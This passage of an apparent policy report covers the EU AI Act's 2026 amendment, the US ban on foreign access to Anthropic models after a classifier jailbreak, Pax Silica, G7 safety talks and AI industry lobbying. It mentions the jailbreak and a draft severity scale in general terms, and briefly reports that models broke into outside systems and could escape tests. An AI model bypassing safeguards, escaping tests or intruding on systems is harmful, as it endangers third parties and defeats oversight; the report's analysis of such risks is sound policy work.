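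Helberg's argument about costs is harder to judge. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, RAND, 2026) attributes the compliance burden to the combined effect of EU data protection law, sector-specific rules and national policies, not to the AI Act itself. If that is right, weakening the Act would save companies less than the Act's critics expect. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, so estimates of their cost are still largely forecasts.

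### What the EU delayed or cut

If US pressure loosened the EU's AI rules, the effects should appear in the 2026 amendment, the only major revision of the AI Act so far. The table lists the main changes that made the Act less demanding.

| Subject | Original Act | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | From August 2026 for sensitive uses and August 2027 for products | Sixteen and twelve months later |
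| Marking AI-generated content | From August 2026 | Four extra months for systems already on the market |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it, with no guaranteed level |
| AI in machinery | High-risk duties apply directly | The Commission must write corresponding duties into machinery law by August 2028 |
| Safety components of products | Broad definition | Excludes AI that only adds convenience or improves performance |
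| Overlap with other product laws | Both sets of duties apply | The Commission can limit AI Act duties where the other law protects people equally well |
| Systems in sensitive areas that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Full registration | Shorter registration |
| Simplified quality management | Only for the smallest companies | For all small and medium-sized companies |

Lawmakers also made the Act stricter in places by adding the ninth ban and widening the AI Office's powers. The existing bans and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out. The Commission can no longer approve codes such as the Code of Practice through a formal legal act, but this reduced the Code's status only slightly.

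### Three explanations for the changes

The official explanation is that technical standards and national authorities were late. Lawmakers wrote in the amendment's recitals that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected and threatened to raise costs further. There is also good evidence for this outside the recitals. European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. In November 2025, the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support, with the present dates as the latest possible start. It would not have needed this mechanism if it had only wanted to please Washington. Lawmakers then made those dates fixed.

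Late standards do not explain the permanent cuts, such as relaxing the duty on staff training and taking machinery out of the Act's direct reach. They also did not make a delay unavoidable, because the Act lets the Commission write its own technical specifications if standards are missing.

European worries about competitiveness explain these choices better than US pressure does. In September 2024, two months before Trump's election, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi published a report for the Commission on Europe's economic weakness. The European Parliament's research service later noted that the Commission's plans for AI now included cutting red tape and echoed one of Draghi's recommendations (EPRS, 2025). In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The first aims in the Commission's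 explanatory memorandum for the amendment are to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens. The change on machinery also helps an industry in which Germany and Italy are strong, and the simpler paperwork helps smaller European companies.

The evidence for American pressure is mostly timing and contacts. The Commission proposed the amendment after months of tariff threats. That November, the Financial Times quoted a senior EU official as saying Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. This is the strongest evidence that the US played some part, although the official described the contacts as part of a wider effort to simplify EU law. None of the amendment's 47 recitals mentions the United States, but this is weak evidence against US influence because lawmakers would be unlikely to admit giving in to a threat.

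The content of the amendment is better evidence, and it does not fit a concession to Washington. The 2025 US letter was about general-purpose models, and the amendment did not change the duties for those models. It also strengthened the AI Office, which mainly supervises American developers. Lutnick made his steel offer five days after the Commission published its proposal, so the offer cannot have prompted the proposal. The EU also received nothing visible in return. The steel tariff was still 50% when Šefčovič gave his interview, and Helberg was still attacking the AI Act more than four months after the Commission proposed to delay parts of it.

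The three explanations overlap. Late standards made a delay easy to defend, and worries about competitiveness made lawmakers willing to cut more than the standards problem required. American pressure probably helped the Europeans who already wanted a lighter law. Helberg cited Draghi when he criticised European regulation. Velliet (2026), in a study for the French research institute Ifri, found that the US strategy relies partly on European businesses, far-right lawmakers and non-governmental organisations that oppose digital regulation. Such influence is hard to separate from domestic politics. Records of the Commission's meetings with American officials in autumn 2025 would help, particularly if they showed which adjustments the Americans requested.

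Pressure on enforcement would be even harder to detect, because no text is amended when the Commission decides not to open a case. The Google fine shows that the talks did not stop the Commission from acting under the DMA. There is much less evidence for the AI Act, since the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, nine days after Trump's threat. In November, it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, an early test of how strictly it will use these powers against American companies.

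## Access to frontier models, security pacts and the dispute over international rules

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most capable models for 18 days. Until then, the EU and the US had mostly argued about the rules that American models should follow in Europe. The ban raised the question of whether Europeans could rely on access to American models. Thirteen days into the ban, the EU joined a US-led alliance on AI supply chains, but some member states objected when the US tried to widen it in November. The US turned down a French plan for a G7 group on AI safety and rejected the idea of global rules.

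### The access order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to be for help with hacking.

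Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, found a "jailbreak", a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior American officials, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the directive. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

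The letter relied on export controls. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), so the letter applied to a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a bank in Frankfurt. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the public procedure that a new rule needs. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. The letter in effect created a licence requirement for two models, though only where foreigners were involved.

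Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality. If developers build such controls, a future order could shut out only foreigners. That would disrupt American customers much less and make it easier for Washington to issue such orders again.

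The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disputed what it had heard from officials, arguing that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two weeks of tests, reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and every other model that Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order denied Europeans a capability that they could still get from a Chinese developer.

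Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a transparent process based on technical facts.

### The European reaction

The European Commission responded on Sunday 14 June. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised "serious cybersecurity concerns" but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen wrote on social media that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

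American officials had claimed for more than a year that the EU's digital laws discriminated against American companies. The AI Act applies to providers both inside and outside the EU, whereas the order of 12 June singled people out by nationality. The Commission therefore had a good argument but no obvious way to make Washington act on it.

Many European politicians concluded that Europe needed its own models. The liberal Renew Europe group in the European Parliament condemned the decision and called for faster investment in research, digital infrastructure and computing capacity (Aziz-Rohlje, *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models*, 2026). French political leaders urged their government to speed up its support for Mistral, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

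The ban also directly harmed security. Before the order, Anthropic had given hospitals, power companies, water suppliers and other organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. Accounts differ on whether ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access. The Next Web lists it among the bodies that lost access but also reports that it was still negotiating for access a few days earlier.

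The Commission argued that existing EU laws on cybersecurity and AI could help Europe manage the risks of such models on its own terms, which is only partly true. The AI Office can have a model corrected or withdrawn from the European market, but it cannot make a foreign company supply one. An order like the one in June could also hinder the AI Office's evaluations, because its staff are foreign nationals under American law.

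Zach Meyers, director of research at the Brussels think tank CERRE, told the Associated Press that Europe, Canada and others "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lose access to advanced models (Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026)). He described a general anxiety in Europe about relying on other countries for strategic infrastructure, and a desire to do something about it, "whatever that is".

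Europe will need years to reduce this dependence. The Commission had presented a package on technological sovereignty that month, with plans to support European AI and chips. The German Marshall Fund points out that Trump will have left office before many of its provisions are due to take effect. Europe also has few AI developers to build on, and one of them, Germany's Aleph Alpha, now belongs to the Canadian company Cohere.

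### "Trusted partners" at the G7 summit

G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, three days after the order. Western allies arrived unsettled because their old fears of an American "kill switch" seemed to have been confirmed (Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026)). At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations discussed a way around the ban with the Americans, mainly Lutnick. Under the plan, the US would let selected "trusted partners" use advanced models from companies such as Anthropic. The partners could be countries or companies, one diplomat said in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

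Trump's executive order of 2 June had used the same phrase for those who receive a new model before its general release. The idea at Evian was to extend this selection to foreigners. Allies could have used the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, but Washington could have withdrawn access at its discretion. A list of countries could also have divided the EU, because only three of its 27 members belong to the G7.

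Allies seemed to have little power to bargain over the terms. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. The ban applied to Britain even though its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

On 17 June the leaders had lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several smaller developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also met Trump at the summit, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a threat to national security. The Commission held its own talks with the White House about access to Fable 5, a commercial product that any European company could have bought a week earlier.

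### How access was restored

On 26 June the US government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, or to let foreigners use them (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign partners with the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

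Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon found. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Specialists at CAISI, the American testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

The company also made four promises to the US government:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them
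- quick notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry

The announcement contains no similar promises to the EU. The AI Office can legally demand some of the same information, but its enforcement powers took effect only in August. Those powers do not guarantee it access to a model before release.

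European pressure probably had little effect on the result. The UK had received a flat refusal, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. The controls ended after Anthropic changed its safeguards and Amodei met Trump. The trusted-partners plan was no longer urgent once the ban ended, and it is unclear whether the governments pursued it further.

### What Pax Silica is

The Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the EU on 25 June, while the ban was still in force. Pax Silica is an American-led alliance to secure the supply chains behind AI, which cover critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and data centres. Jacob Helberg of the State Department leads it. The initiative aims to build a coalition that can compete with China in these supply chains (Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*).

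The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with seven countries, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), although the Atlantic Council counts eleven. By late June the members included Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Finland and Sweden (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)). The Netherlands matters most to the plan because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

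Governments have signed three separate texts, which are easy to confuse.

| | Pax Silica Declaration | AI Opportunity Statement | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | December 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Subject | Supply chains for AI | Wider access to AI, its development and use, digital infrastructure | Economic security in general, including sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure |
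| Signatories | Seven at first, 25 by August 2026 | 35 countries | The US and nine others |

The European Commission presented its signing of the Pax Silica declaration as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty, and said it expected more resilient chip supplies and new opportunities for European businesses (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). French critics called the alliance an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Commission responded that the declaration is a political statement with no legal force.

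Both sides have a point, because Europe depends on China for many minerals and on the US for frontier models. Pax Silica could reduce Europe's dependence on China while deepening its dependence on the US. The declaration's opening, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, recalls Trump's call for alliances that promote "the adoption of trusted technology", which in practice will often mean American technology. Membership also gave no protection against the ban, as citizens of Britain and Japan, both founding members, lost access on 12 June like everyone else.

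### The European objections of November 2026

In November the US tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their regulatory autonomy (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026).

The signed text uses broad definitions. "Sensitive technologies" include software, materials and technical knowledge, as well as the parts, raw materials and production methods behind them. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, power systems and digital platforms. These details come from Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the State Department and the Financial Times.

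The dispute over "superintelligence" followed Trump's September order on the wording of federal documents. Researchers usually reserve the word for AI far more capable than people, but the order made it a synonym for AI in general. The AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but has no category of superintelligence. A European government that signed a text using the word could not be sure whether its commitments covered every chatbot or only the most powerful systems.

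The reference to digital platforms best explains the worry about autonomy. The EU regulates the largest platforms, most of them American, and has fined several. If all signatories share responsibility for protecting platforms, Washington could argue that a fine on Google breaks the pact. American officials could also raise European digital law in one of the five working groups the US proposed, which deals with policy frameworks that encourage innovation.

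European governments had good reason to ask for clearer wording this time. The joint statement of August 2025 had no legal force and did not define the "unjustified" digital trade barriers it covered. Its promise on those barriers had not kept Trump from threatening new tariffs within days.

### What was signed in San Francisco

On 15 November the US signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. No EU member state signed it.

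The signatories agreed to diversify their supply chains and to work together against economic coercion, disruptions and "non-market" policies, a phrase that usually refers to China. They did not agree on a common list of technologies to control or on binding limits on exports to China. Helberg told the Financial Times that the tools for designing chips, the machines for making them and the ports for shipping them may be in different countries. In his view, the declaration matters because the signatories now share responsibility for securing them all.

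It is also unclear how the US would pay for the planned $250 million fund and $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, or how it would check their results (Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)).

China objected strongly. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security.

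The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign later that week, according to Guancha. They may not have, since Bureaucracy Times still counted only the US and nine partners on 3 December. This is weak evidence, because the article may describe the original ceremony.

### The French plan for a G7 working group

France, which holds the G7 presidency in 2026, tried to organise cooperation on the safety of the models themselves. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, met her G7 counterparts in September and October to win support for a high-level working group. The group would have assessed the safety of the most advanced models and let governments exchange information about risks and incidents. *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Κουνέλη, 2026), a Greek report of a Politico story, gives the best account.

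The timing made sense because the companies had just admitted that their models had broken into outside systems. A model that escapes a test in California can attack a computer in Lyon, and the French government has no right to be told about it by the US government. Incident reports to the AI Office do not help Canada or Japan either.

The ministers discussed the group by video on 20 October. The G7 issued no joint statement, but France, which held the presidency, published its own summary. According to the summary, the ministers had considered closer coordination and a high-level group. On 4 November Le Hénanff told the French Senate that the initiative had failed. She said the US was unwilling to sign a statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for the results of its own evaluation.

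A White House official objected that the proposed body had no clearly defined responsibilities and would create unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", an initiative that brings government and industry together to speed up innovation and make the use of AI models safe.

The complaint about responsibilities resembles the one European governments made about Pax Silica a week later. It may be fair, since the published accounts do not explain who would have run the tests or how the group would have protected companies' secrets. But governments usually settle such details in negotiations, which the US declined to continue. The bureaucracy argument is weaker, because a small group for exchanging incident reports needs few staff.

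Washington may also have wanted to protect American companies from EU regulation, though its official did not mention this. France, Germany and Italy are all subject to the AI Act, and if the group had found a serious flaw in an American model, the AI Office could have used the finding against the company. CAISI's instructions to guard against foreign regulation of American technology are consistent with this motive, but there is no direct evidence that they influenced the decision.

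Le Hénanff said France would continue with its European partners, and she proposed reopening the G7 talks in December. She has little time left, because the US takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027 and will then set the agenda.

### A channel with China

The US has been more open to talking about AI risks with China, its main rival. American and Chinese economic officials met on 20 September, shortly before a summit of the two countries' leaders, and discussed a channel for communicating concerns about AI (Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026)). It is unclear whether the leaders then set up the channel.

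Washington considered such a channel with Beijing in September but refused its allies a working group in October. The two plans differ in what they require of the US. A channel lets one government warn the other or ask about an incident. It needs no joint tests or shared conclusions, and China could not use it to fine American companies. The French group would have assessed the models, most of which are American, and half of the other G7 members apply a law that can penalise the companies that make them.

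Escalation is also less of a concern with Europe than with China. If a Chinese model attacked an American power grid, the US would urgently need to know whether someone in Beijing had ordered it, a question that an incident involving Mistral would hardly raise. Washington might have found it harder to refuse a simple warning channel among the G7 countries than the more ambitious French plan.

### The dispute over global rules

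After the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI rules with Congress, though she expected this to take time. The European case for such rules is that models cross borders. In June both Regnier and Virkkunen had described the risks of powerful models as a shared challenge, and Regnier added that it was "not one confined to a single jurisdiction or company". The EU also has a commercial interest, because companies that sell in Europe already have to follow the AI Act and similar global rules would mainly add costs for competitors elsewhere.

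Trump rejected the idea later the same month. At talks with Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)). Trump had said in May that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

That reason is stronger against national rules than against global ones. A rule that slows only American companies helps their Chinese competitors, but one that binds both countries does not necessarily change who is ahead. Trump could answer that China might sign and then cheat, and that nobody has a proven way to check how another country trains its models. This is a serious problem, and supporters of global rules would do more to address it by working on verification than by collecting signatures.

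Xi's remark put China publicly closer to the European position than the US was. But China can support the principle that people should control AI without accepting foreign inspectors or anything like the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights.

There is also a limit to what von der Leyen can hope for from Congress. It cannot negotiate a treaty, but it could realistically pass a federal law with duties similar to Europe's.

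### Which forms of cooperation still work

Cooperation is strongest on supply chains. Both sides want to depend less on China, and the original Pax Silica Declaration required no changes to AI laws. The November dispute suggests that such cooperation works only if the texts avoid regulation. Helberg's team can probably still get European signatures on specific projects for minerals or chip production, even if the broader declaration remains a problem.

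Crisis contacts also exist, but they gave Europeans little influence. Officials met at Evian and the Commission reached the White House, yet the ban ended on terms worked out by Anthropic and the US government. Meyers's warning about vulnerability applies to all such arrangements, including a trusted-partners scheme, because none of them would stop Washington from suddenly issuing a new order.

The joint EU-US bodies on AI safety have stopped working or never started, and most contact now runs through the companies. Anthropic worked with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute on tests before it released Fable 5, and it answers to the AI Office under European law. Each government therefore learns about the same model mainly from the company. This is consistent with RAND's conclusion that the EU and the US underuse their existing institutions. The AI Office and CAISI could compare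 test methods without a new council or a ministers' statement.

The severity of jailbreaks would be a practical place to start. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others because governments have no agreed standard for when to act. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion because much weaker models could do the same things.

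The AI Office and CAISI could each use such a scale under their own rules and still disagree about how to respond to a high score. They should not let the companies design it, because the companies have an interest in low scores. If the two bodies had agreed on a scale by June, Lutnick could still have issued his order, but European officials could have asked him for the score and checked it themselves.

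## What industry leaders say in public and what their companies lobby for

Industry leaders often call for AI regulation in general while their companies ask lawmakers to narrow particular rules. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, toured Europe in May 2023 and spoke of the need for global rules, the company had been lobbying for almost a year against treating its models as high-risk under the AI Act. The final Act gave OpenAI much of what it wanted but also contains duties for general-purpose models that the company had not requested.

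### How companies reach lawmakers and officials

Companies lobby most directly in private meetings. In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held were with industry, according to figures cited in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In Washington, industry employed 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. One expert interviewed for the study said that elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because a refusal looks like a snub.

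Companies also answer public consultations. A US agency that proposes a rule must invite written comments and consider them, but it does not have to follow them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) cites a study of 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies mentioned a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

Trade associations lobby for many companies at once. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI. Two European experts thought the largest members have the most control over an association's position, which officials may mistake for the view of the whole industry. A company can therefore support regulation under its own name while its association lobbies against it.

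Expert groups and standards committees get less attention. The group that wrote the EU's 2019 definition of trustworthy AI included people from Google, IBM and SAP. Standards committees now matter more, because their work helps determine what counts as complying with the AI Act. A large company can pay engineers to attend their meetings for years, which few consumer groups can afford.

Campaign money matters much more in the US than in the EU. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. A European political party can accept at most €18,000 a year from any one donor.

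Companies also hire people who know how governments work. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, took a public policy job at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a Mistral adviser and shareholder, and lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have helped the company. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

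### Sam Altman's European tour

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to withdraw the licence. Eight days later, at University College London, he told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that his main concern was the law's high-risk category, which might cover ChatGPT and GPT-4. Altman also called the law "not inherently flawed" and said he would prefer something between the European and American approaches.

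Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, replied the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", according to Malay Mail (2023). He denied that a clear legal framework was holding up generative AI in Europe, and he insisted that the rules were not negotiable, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. Altman had told Reuters that the current draft would be "overregulating" but that he had heard it would be "pulled back". On 26 May he said OpenAI had no plans to leave Europe.

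Altman's remark was milder than the word "blackmail" suggests, because it applied only if OpenAI was unable to comply. It also came too late to have much effect on Parliament's text. On 11 May, before he reached London, the responsible committees had voted for separate duties for foundation models instead of classifying them all as high-risk. His concern still had some basis, because the Council of the EU's version could have applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems.

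### OpenAI's lobbying paper

Four weeks after the London remark, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. TIME had obtained the paper and records of meetings through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees had first met Commission officials in June 2022 and worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like," a Commission source told Perrigo. OpenAI did so in the September paper, two months before it released ChatGPT.

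OpenAI's best argument was about an exemption in a French proposal of June 2022. The maker of a general-purpose system could avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, but would lose the exemption if it had good reason to think that people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this gave companies a reason not to investigate misuse. It suggested exempting providers that excluded high-risk uses, regularly assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

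Perrigo compared the paper with the version of the Act that Parliament adopted in June 2023. The table compares the paper with the law as adopted in 2024.

| What OpenAI asked for | What the final AI Act does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems from high-risk rules if the provider excludes high-risk uses and works to prevent misuse | Does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, but gives their providers separate duties, with stricter ones for systemic risk | Largely met, with new duties added |
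| Do not treat text and image generators as high-risk because their output can pass for human work; rely on transparency rules | Requires disclosure and machine-readable marking instead | Met |
| Allow safety updates without a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the rules | Allows changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment; has no general exemption for safety updates | Partly met |
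| Keep tools that draft job descriptions or exam questions out of the high-risk category | Exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those doing preparatory tasks, unless they profile people | Largely met |
| Let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list quickly | Lets it do so by delegated act, under conditions | Met |

It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI achieved itself. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that put AI to a high-risk use, rather than those that build general-purpose systems. The Czech government, which chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2022, had proposed the power to remove uses from the list before OpenAI wrote its paper. That autumn, the US government told the EU that applying the Act's risk management duties to every general-purpose provider would be "very burdensome,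 technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

Critics of the paper overstated their case in places. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, told Perrigo. That was true of the rule on text and image generators, but the final Act also contains the new duties for general-purpose models. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, read the paper as a request to "trust us to self-regulate", but OpenAI had proposed making misuse assessments a legal condition of the exemption. Leufer's criticism is still partly fair, because the proposed wording did not specify who would judge whether a company's measures were reasonable.

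Altman's testimony and OpenAI's paper are logically consistent, because a government can license a few very powerful models without applying high-risk rules to every general-purpose system. But a licence is stricter than anything the AI Act requires of model developers, and the paper did not propose one. A European official who had heard only the Senate testimony would have overestimated how much regulation OpenAI was asking for in Brussels.

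### What technology companies spend on lobbying

Large technology companies declare €73 million in annual spending on EU lobbying, nearly 60% more than in 2020 and more than any other sector, according to *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026). Meta spends €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million. The figures come from LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026), produced with Corporate Europe Observatory, another lobbying watchdog. The study adds up the EU Transparency Register entries of the 173 companies and associations that declare at least €1 million a year, about €382 million in total.

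The same two groups put the whole digital industry's lobbying spending at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The ten largest spenders accounted for €49 million of it, according to Kroet. One of the ten is the trade association Digital Europe, whose members include many of the same companies.

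AI was the most common subject of this lobbying in the first half of 2025, when the largest companies held an average of three lobbying meetings a day, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Amazon met Commission officials most often, while Meta had the most meetings with members of the European Parliament.

The largest technology companies spend $226,000 a day lobbying Congress, according to an advocacy group's count reported in April in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026). That is about $82 million a year if the figure is an average over calendar days. Specialist AI developers started from a much lower level. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, while Meta reported more than $24 million.

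### What the registers miss

None of these totals shows how much companies spend on AI policy. Meta's €10 million also covers lobbying on privacy, advertising and competition law. US reports list the subjects lobbyists worked on but do not break down the spending by subject.

The EU register also has gaps. According to Daniel Freund (2026), a German Green member of the European Parliament, registration is not a legal requirement and there are no effective sanctions, which affects the quality of the data. Large companies still have a reason to register, because officials may refuse to meet unregistered lobbyists. The *Lobby League* leaves out everyone who declares less than €1 million and describes its total as an underestimate. Some money may also be counted twice, once by a company that pays a membership fee and again by its trade association.

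In the US, an employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying generally does not have to register as a lobbyist. Lobbying reports also leave out most advertising, grants to think tanks and campaign donations. A phone call from the head of a company to the president may not appear anywhere, though it may have more effect than most reported lobbying. Such calls reportedly preceded Trump's rejection of the draft order in May 2026.

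### Research on regulatory capture

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Lobbying alone does not meet this definition. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies control most of the resources, and those companies know far more than regulators do. Regulators also struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more, as von Knebel notes in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila.

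In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They asked which forms of influence mattered most in US policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, ahead of direct advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10) and control of information (9). Agenda-setting includes arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race, or publishing a company safety policy that lawmakers then use as their starting point.

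Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US policy. They were more worried about weak rules, or none, than about large companies using strict rules to shut out competitors. Only three discussed effects on competition. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews took place before the Trump administration changed US policy.

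Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, private meetings and retaliation against critics, and looked for them in 100 articles. Two people labelled each article and then resolved their disagreements. The team found 249 instances of these mechanisms, and the most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. They want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

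The study's count is weak evidence of how common capture is. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection that experts had gathered because they concerned AI regulation and capture, and the other 75 came from Reuters coverage around three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second, so the choice of articles greatly affected the count. The list of mechanisms is also very broad, since it includes breaking copyright law and exaggerating what a product can do. The two people labelling the articles initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. The study is more useful as a catalogue of methods, though by its own account it cannot show whether any of them changed a rule.

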